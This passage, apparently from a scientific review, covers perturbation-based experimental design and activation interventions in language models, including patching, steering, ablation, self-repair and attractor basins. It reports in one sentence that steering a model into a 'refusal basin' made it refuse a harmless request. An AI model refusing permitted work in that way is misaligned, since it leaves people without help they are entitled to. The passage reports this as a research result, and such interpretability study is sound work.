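When the experimenter knows too little to calculate an optimal perturbation, using varied perturbations is a reasonable substitute. Tolle and colleagues tested this on their simulated network with two stable states. They compared pulses of constant or varied strength, delivered at regular or irregular intervals, and kept the total number of pulses the same.

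Varying the strength of the pulses improved the recovery of the hidden variables more (effect size 1.86) than irregular timing did (0.71). An effect size of 1 means that the average improved by one standard deviation. Identical pulses at regular intervals gave the worst results.

The earlier comparison between the bistable rule x' = x − x³ and the linear rule x' = −2(x − 1) suggests why the strength of the push matters so much. With a noise of 0.1 and a measurement four time units later, a push of −0.9 from +1, which stops short of the threshold, separates the rules by about 0.01 nats. A push of −1.1, which crosses the threshold, separates them by almost 200. An experimenter who knew where the threshold was would use only the stronger push, but one who doesn't can find it by trying a range of strengths.

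Tolle and colleagues scored the protocols by how well the fitted model recovered the hidden variables, not by how often it led to the right choice between mechanisms. The ranking might differ for other rival models. For example, the timing of a pulse could matter more in a feedforward chain, where the pulse's effect depends on how far the signal has travelled.

### When the true mechanism is not on the list

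The main objection to all these methods is that the quality of a design depends on which candidate models the experimenter lists. Suppose the circuit leaks with a time constant of 5, but the experimenter considers only a leaky unit with a time constant of 1 and a perfect integrator. Two time units after a push of 0.2, the activity is displaced by 0.134. This is closer to the integrator's 0.2 than to the leaky unit's 0.027, so after 40 trials the odds typically favour the integrator by more than a million to 1. Yet the average measurement is about four standard errors below the integrator's prediction.

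Comparing models only with one another cannot show that all of them are wrong. Olofsson and colleagues describe a remedy that Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed in 1983, which is to test each model separately. If a model is right, its errors should be no larger than the known noise, so a chi-squared test can reject any model whose errors are too large. The test can reject every candidate, in which case the experimenter needs to look for another model.

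The result doesn't show which mechanism to add, because it fits a chain as well as a slow leak. A ten-stage chain that receives the same push at its eighth stage would also be displaced by about 0.135 after two time units.

A good fit can also be misleading. If the push reaches the first stage of the chain instead, almost all of it remains after two time units, and the integrator fits the result. The experiment separates the two listed models very well, but the chain, which is not on the list, behaves like the integrator in it.

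Experimenters can guard against this by reserving some trials for perturbations that the listed models give no reason to try. Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm already spreads half its trials over all directions. Pagnier and colleagues suggest adding an occasional random signal, though they aim to find parameters that the designed signals miss. Such trials are inefficient if the list is complete, but only they are likely to reveal a mechanism that nobody thought of.

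Another approach is to make the design less dependent on the models. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that designs based on a wrong model can be ineffective or even counterproductive, and treats the choice of experiment as a worst-case problem. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) finds that robust designs resemble the conditions in which the model will later be used and avoid magnifying its errors. That advice is meant for accurate prediction, and it partly conflicts with telling rival models apart, because models that agree on normal activity differ only in states the circuit rarely visits.

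Pagnier and colleagues also propose generating the candidate models with algorithms that search for equations, then designing inputs to choose among them. The candidates would then depend less on what researchers already believe. But an algorithm given only normal activity has the same limits as any other fit to such data, so its first list may not contain the right mechanism either.

Researchers often add a model to the list of candidates because an experiment has contradicted every model already on it, as happened when excitatory pulses led to the null-position model of the zebrafish eye-position integrator. A model added this way needs to be tested with a new perturbation, preferably one for which it and its closest rival make clearly different predictions.

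## Activation interventions in language models

In a language model, an experimenter can set any internal value exactly, record every unit, and rerun the same input with and without the change. In a brain stimulation experiment, the experimenter has to estimate how much each stimulus changes the activity.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes a contribution from the list and adds it. This running total is the residual stream. If x(l) is the stream that enters layer l, then

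x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

The contribution f_l has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) lists earlier work that treats layers as time steps. On that view, the stream at one token follows a trajectory through state space, and the streams at earlier tokens act as its outside input.

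### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, saves the residual stream at one layer and token, and then overwrites the stream at the same place during a run on a target prompt. This is like a clamp that lasts for one step, after which the remaining layers run as usual.

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) built directions for concepts such as betrayal. They averaged the stream over 20 sentences about betrayal, subtracted the average over 20 contrasting sentences, and scaled the result to length 1. They added α times this direction at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength of the intervention.

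Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zero or with its average over many prompts.

Suppose a model has two layers and a stream that holds a single number. The first layer adds twice the stream's value, and the second subtracts half of it. Prompt A starts the stream at 2 and prompt B starts it at 4. The table shows what happens to prompt A.

| Intervention on prompt A | Stream after the first layer | Output |
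| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 3 |
| Patch in the stream from prompt B | 12 | 6 |
| Add 1 after the first layer | 7 | 3.5 |
| Replace the first layer's contribution with zero | 2 | 1 |
| Replace it with its average over both prompts | 8 | 4 |

The first layer raises the output on prompt A compared with no contribution but lowers it compared with the layer's average contribution, so the two ablations change the output in opposite directions.

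### A push lasts by default

If the experimenter adds a small push d to the stream, the next layer changes it to

d(l+1) ≈ d(l) + J_l d(l)

where J_l is the derivative of the layer's contribution with respect to the stream. A layer that does not respond to the push has J_l d = 0, so the push passes through unchanged.

Activity in a leaky neuron decays, so a push that lasts needs an explanation. A transformer's residual stream copies everything forward, so a lasting push there is not evidence of an attractor. Results are informative when the push shrinks or grows. If the push lies along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue −0.2 in each of ten layers, 11% of it remains at the end. With an eigenvalue of 0 all of it remains, and with +0.2 it becomes about six times as large.

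The choice of measure also matters, because the stream usually gets longer with depth. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) perturbed the first token and tracked the cosine distance between the perturbed and unperturbed streams, which depends only on the angle between them. The slowest perturbation to fade lasted 6.84 layers, and the fastest that the method could measure reliably lasted 1.27. Cosine distance keeps growth of the stream from being mistaken for growth of the perturbation, but it can also make layers seem to correct a perturbation whose length hasn't changed. If a perturbation of length 1 at right angles to the stream stays constant while the stream grows from length 10 to 40, the cosine distance falls to about a sixteenth of its original value.

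### Later layers that make up for earlier ones

Researchers first observed active correction when they ablated parts of a language model and the output hardly changed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called this self-repair and used a small model to distinguish it from erasure. In the small model, an input u sets an early component x = u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u), where f is a later component.

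| Mechanism | Normal run with u = 2 | After setting x to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure: f = −x | f = −2, y = 0 | f = 0, y = 0 |
| Self-repair: f = u only if x has been changed | f = 0, y = 2 | f = 2, y = 2 |

Recording f as well as the output separates the two mechanisms. In both cases, x would appear to do nothing if only the output were recorded. Self-repair also requires the later component to receive u from somewhere other than x, just as a silenced hemisphere in a mouse needs an intact copy of the plan to recover it.

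Rushing and Nanda (2024) continued this work in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) then found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that correction also happens without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between contributions from neighbouring layers was about −0.2, while contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

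A common cause could also produce this pattern, so Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition rose roughly in line with the factor. When they removed the contribution, some layers, mainly early ones, wrote in its direction instead and partly replaced it. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that the replacement may be a separate kind of self-repair.

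They also calculated J for the responding layer and averaged it with its transpose to make its eigenvectors orthogonal. Along the strongest directions of the previous layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered near −1, which cancels a push in a single layer, and near +0.5, which enlarges it by half. In pairs of layers without the correction, the eigenvalues had a single peak at 0, the value for plain copying.

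This is strong evidence that some directions do not persist by default. But an eigenvalue of −1 in the averaged matrix means only that nothing remains in the original direction. The layer may have moved the push into another direction, as the coupled two-unit network did when y decayed and drove x.

Hahami and colleagues' measurements suggest that a perturbation can fade where it was injected while its effects grow elsewhere. They injected concept directions into one of five sentences at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model which sentence had received the injection. The displacement along the injected direction shrank approximately exponentially over the following layers. Meanwhile, information about the answer built up in the residual stream at the final token. A readout of that stream was correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, where guessing gives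 20%.

### Plateaus and thresholds

A perturbation that fades when small but takes full effect when large suggests discrete attractors. Several groups have looked for this pattern by moving the residual stream gradually from one state to another. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* used GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, and pairs of prompts that differed only in their last token. The researchers blended the two early activations at that token in varying proportions, patched each blend into the model, and compared the output with those of the two original prompts.

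For some pairs, the output changed steadily with the blend. For others, it stayed close to one prompt's output, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the other's. The flat stretches became flatter and the switch sharper with each additional layer between the patch and the measurement.

The bistable rule from earlier sections behaves the same way. If each layer adds half of x − x³ to the state x, starting states of 0.2 and 0.8 both end up within 0.01 of 1 after six layers, while a starting state of −0.2 ends up within 0.01 of −1.

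When the researchers held the MLP outputs constant across all the blends, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The correction therefore happens mainly within a single token's stream and does not depend on changes in what that token receives from other tokens. Patrawala and colleagues did not find opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so plateaus probably don't depend on such opposition.

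The architecture does not produce plateaus by itself. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found none in models with random weights. They appeared during training, and their boundaries became sharper as training continued. The boundaries were also sharper in larger models.

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether models are especially sensitive to directions that carry a meaning, such as the difference between "he" and "she" sentences. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 by increasing angles without changing its length and measured the response at the second-to-last layer.

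If a single matrix determined the response, as in the linear equation for small pushes, the response's squared size would depend on the squares of the push's components. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim let the exponent vary and measured about 2.3 for meaningful directions across six models and about 2 for random ones. An exponent above 2 means that a push along a mixture of two meaningful directions must be larger than a push along either direction alone to produce the same response.

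The effect is small. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 5% further than either direction alone. But the effect appeared in every model, and no single matrix can produce it.

### Recovery from larger displacements

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the residual stream much further. They found the two directions in which Llama 3.1 8B's stream varied most and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, over the plane defined by those directions. They then replaced the stream with each point in turn and followed its path. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream moved back towards its normal path. After replacements at layer 0, it often ended far away. The deviation was larger still after replacements at layer 31, but almost no layers remain at that depth for the stream to recover.

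The paths were compared with the run for a single prompt, and the recovery has more than one explanation. If the model could still attend to unaltered tokens, it could have used them to restore the information that the replacement erased. The same recovery would occur in a leaky network with outside input.

In some of their experiments in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) removed most of this outside input by deleting all the context except a marker for the beginning of the text. They rotated the stream through a full circle and measured how quickly the output of several layers changed with the angle. The output changed slowly around activations from real text, and any two of these activations usually had a barrier between them where it changed quickly. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance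 had no such barrier. The barrier's height could be used to distinguish natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where guessing gives 0.5.

Finlayson and colleagues call the regions of slow change attracting basins. But their measure shows only that layers stretch some parts of the space less than others, so a push inside a basin could still grow a little. The artificial activations give better evidence for attraction, because their lengths at first changed abnormally from layer to layer but gradually came to change as those of natural activations do.

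On this account, steering works when it moves the stream across a boundary. Finlayson and colleagues pushed the stream of Llama 3 8B Instruct at one token into a basin associated with refusals, and the model refused a harmless request. They also adjusted the strength of a steering vector case by case so that the stream ended up in the basin for Chinese. Compared with a fixed strength, this reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% and increased Chinese tokens by 4%.

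### What later layers do with a steering vector

A steering vector could change the output because a layer converts it into something that later layers maintain, or because the residual stream only carries it forward. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguished these possibilities by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. If the model had already converted the vector, its effect should persist after the subtraction.

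The experiments covered 14 vectors for simple word tasks in two models. In every case, subtracting the vector removed its task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. By that depth, unrelated vectors of the same size had also begun to influence the answer. This is good evidence that adding the vector early did not set up a self-sustaining state, even though its effect reached the output.

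In another experiment, they gave Llama examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. At the final token, they patched in the stream from a prompt with correct examples. Patching every remaining layer made the model choose the right translation on all 64 test prompts, while patching one layer produced almost none of the improvement. The single-layer result was the same in Qwen, a model from Alibaba, when the task was changing verbs from present to past tense. Later layers still had access to the shuffled examples, which may be why the effect of a single patch did not last.

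The usual steering vectors, applied at one layer, produced 54% of the full improvement in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But they were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length, the effect almost vanished.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared the displacement caused by an early steering vector with the steering vectors trained for later layers, and found that the two soon became nearly perpendicular. A displacement that improves reasoning at one layer therefore doesn't turn into the one that would do so at the next, and researchers can't judge how well it persists by looking for similar vectors in later layers.

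### Line attractors need a repeated rule

None of these results establishes a line attractor in an ordinary transformer. An attractor describes where activity goes when the same rule is applied repeatedly, but each transformer layer applies a different rule, and only once per token. Layer 13 may still change a state that is a fixed point of layer 12, meaning that layer 12 adds nothing to it. We can still test whether a perturbed residual stream converges on the unperturbed one, but this is a weaker property than having an attractor.

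Looped, or recurrent-depth, models do apply the same update rule repeatedly. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a design in which the opening layers convert the text into an internal input e. A state s starts as random noise, and a shared core updates it many times, receiving e again at every loop. The closing layers then produce the output.

This design tends to produce a single stable state rather than a line of them. Suppose the core computes 0.8s + 0.2e. The state then approaches e from any starting point, and only 11% of a push remains after ten loops. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, in the stable regime of real looped architectures, the final state depends on the input but not on small changes to the starting state. In neuroscience terms, such a model is a leaky network with outside input.

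Varying the random start also provides a simple perturbation test. If runs on the same text from different starts reach the same final state, that state is a point attractor. If they settle at different places along a line, the core can store a value that the input does not determine. A single run can't distinguish these cases, because its state stops changing in both. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the states of looped models approach fixed points as the number of loops grows, which is compatible with either a point attractor or a line of fixed points.

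Some looped models do not settle. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that probing studies often find either loop-specific fixed points or repeated stages like those of a feedforward model. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) warns that repeated updates can make both the state and any perturbation grow, and proposes a design that limits this growth.

*StateLoop* (2026) gives each token an extra state that persists between loops. Interventions on this state showed that earlier versions remained partly usable at later points, but that prediction also depended on continued updates. Because the earlier versions were only partly usable, the state had probably changed in ways that mattered, so the results support temporary storage better than a perfect line attractor.

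State-space models are also well suited to these experiments, because they carry a state of fixed size from token to token. The simplest kind multiplies its state by a fixed matrix at every token, so the matrix's eigenvalues determine how long a perturbation lasts. Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether the layers of state-space models also correct one another.

### Pushes across generated tokens

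An ordinary transformer also applies a rule repeatedly when it generates text, because it uses the same layers to produce each new token. A perturbation can affect later tokens through the cache, which stores internal states from earlier tokens, or through the generated text itself.

*VERS* (2026) tests a steering method that shortens a reasoning model's answers by reducing expressions of doubt. The method adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer, and its effect does not fade as the answer goes on. The effect lasts mainly because the method keeps adding the vector, not because the edits cause a lasting change of state. Across 789 answers with 1.93 million tokens, the edits strongly changed only the tokens right after a steered break, about 1% of the total. The edited states in the cache had very little effect on the rest.

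The effect of an edit can also continue through the text a model writes. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the residual stream at one written token but left the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

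The model then continued writing. In one version of the task, it followed the altered course at each of the next three states about 86% of the time. This resembles an on-line push to an integrator, but the altered internal state need not have lasted that long, because once the model has written a state based on the altered bit, it can read that state from the text. To test the internal memory alone, an experimenter would have to restore the original text after the first step.

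Generated text can also amplify a small perturbation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of deterministic chaos in reasoning models, in which trajectories that start close together diverge. Some divergence is expected once one generated token differs, because the two runs then receive different inputs. The difference between them then reflects the whole loop in which the model's output becomes its input.

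### Pathways that are normally idle

Exact targeting also makes it easier to see that an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed this for patching a single direction, or subspace.

The example network has three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, but would affect the output if it were active. The third copies the input and passes it to the output, so it alone determines the output in a normal run.

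Suppose the output is 2h₂ + h₃, the target input is 1 and the source input is 3. Before patching, the units are at (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If we patch the direction made of equal parts of the first two units, their sum has to rise from 1 to 3, so each rises by 1. The units are now at (2, 1, 1) and the output is 3, the correct answer for the source input. But if we patch the first two units in full, they become 3 and 0, and the output stays at 1.

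Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole component therefore helps to detect the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reviews this comparison for a task in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. Patching the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP layer increased it by 8%. The check isn't decisive, since patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than patching everything at its site.

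Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Which side is right depends on what the experiment is for. In the coupled network, for example, the push was meant to reveal the idle connection from y to x. Activating an idle pathway is misleading only when researchers want to know which pathway produced the model's normal output. In that case, they must also show that the pathway is active in undisturbed runs.

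### Unnatural states and the choice of baseline

These interventions avoid several sources of doubt in animal experiments. There is no light to spread to neighbouring cells, and researchers can record everywhere a copy of a memory could be stored.

The experimenter can still push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Steering vectors 26 to 77 times the natural size are an extreme case, but a modest push can also create an unusual combination of values. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) assembled artificial activations from components extracted from real ones. Some resembled real activations in one test of sensitivity, but they had no plateaus around them. A push from such a state may therefore grow even if the same push from a natural state would fade.

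Exact control over an intervention also does not guarantee the right comparison. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama whether it had detected an injected concept. When they injected the concept strongly at the first layer, its answers appeared to be 97.3% accurate, after adjustment for its usual preference for "no". But the same injection also made it more inclined to answer "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost identical (correlation 0.999). The unperturbed run was an exact baseline for measuring the injection's effect, but the researchers needed the unrelated questions to see that the effect had nothing to do with detection.
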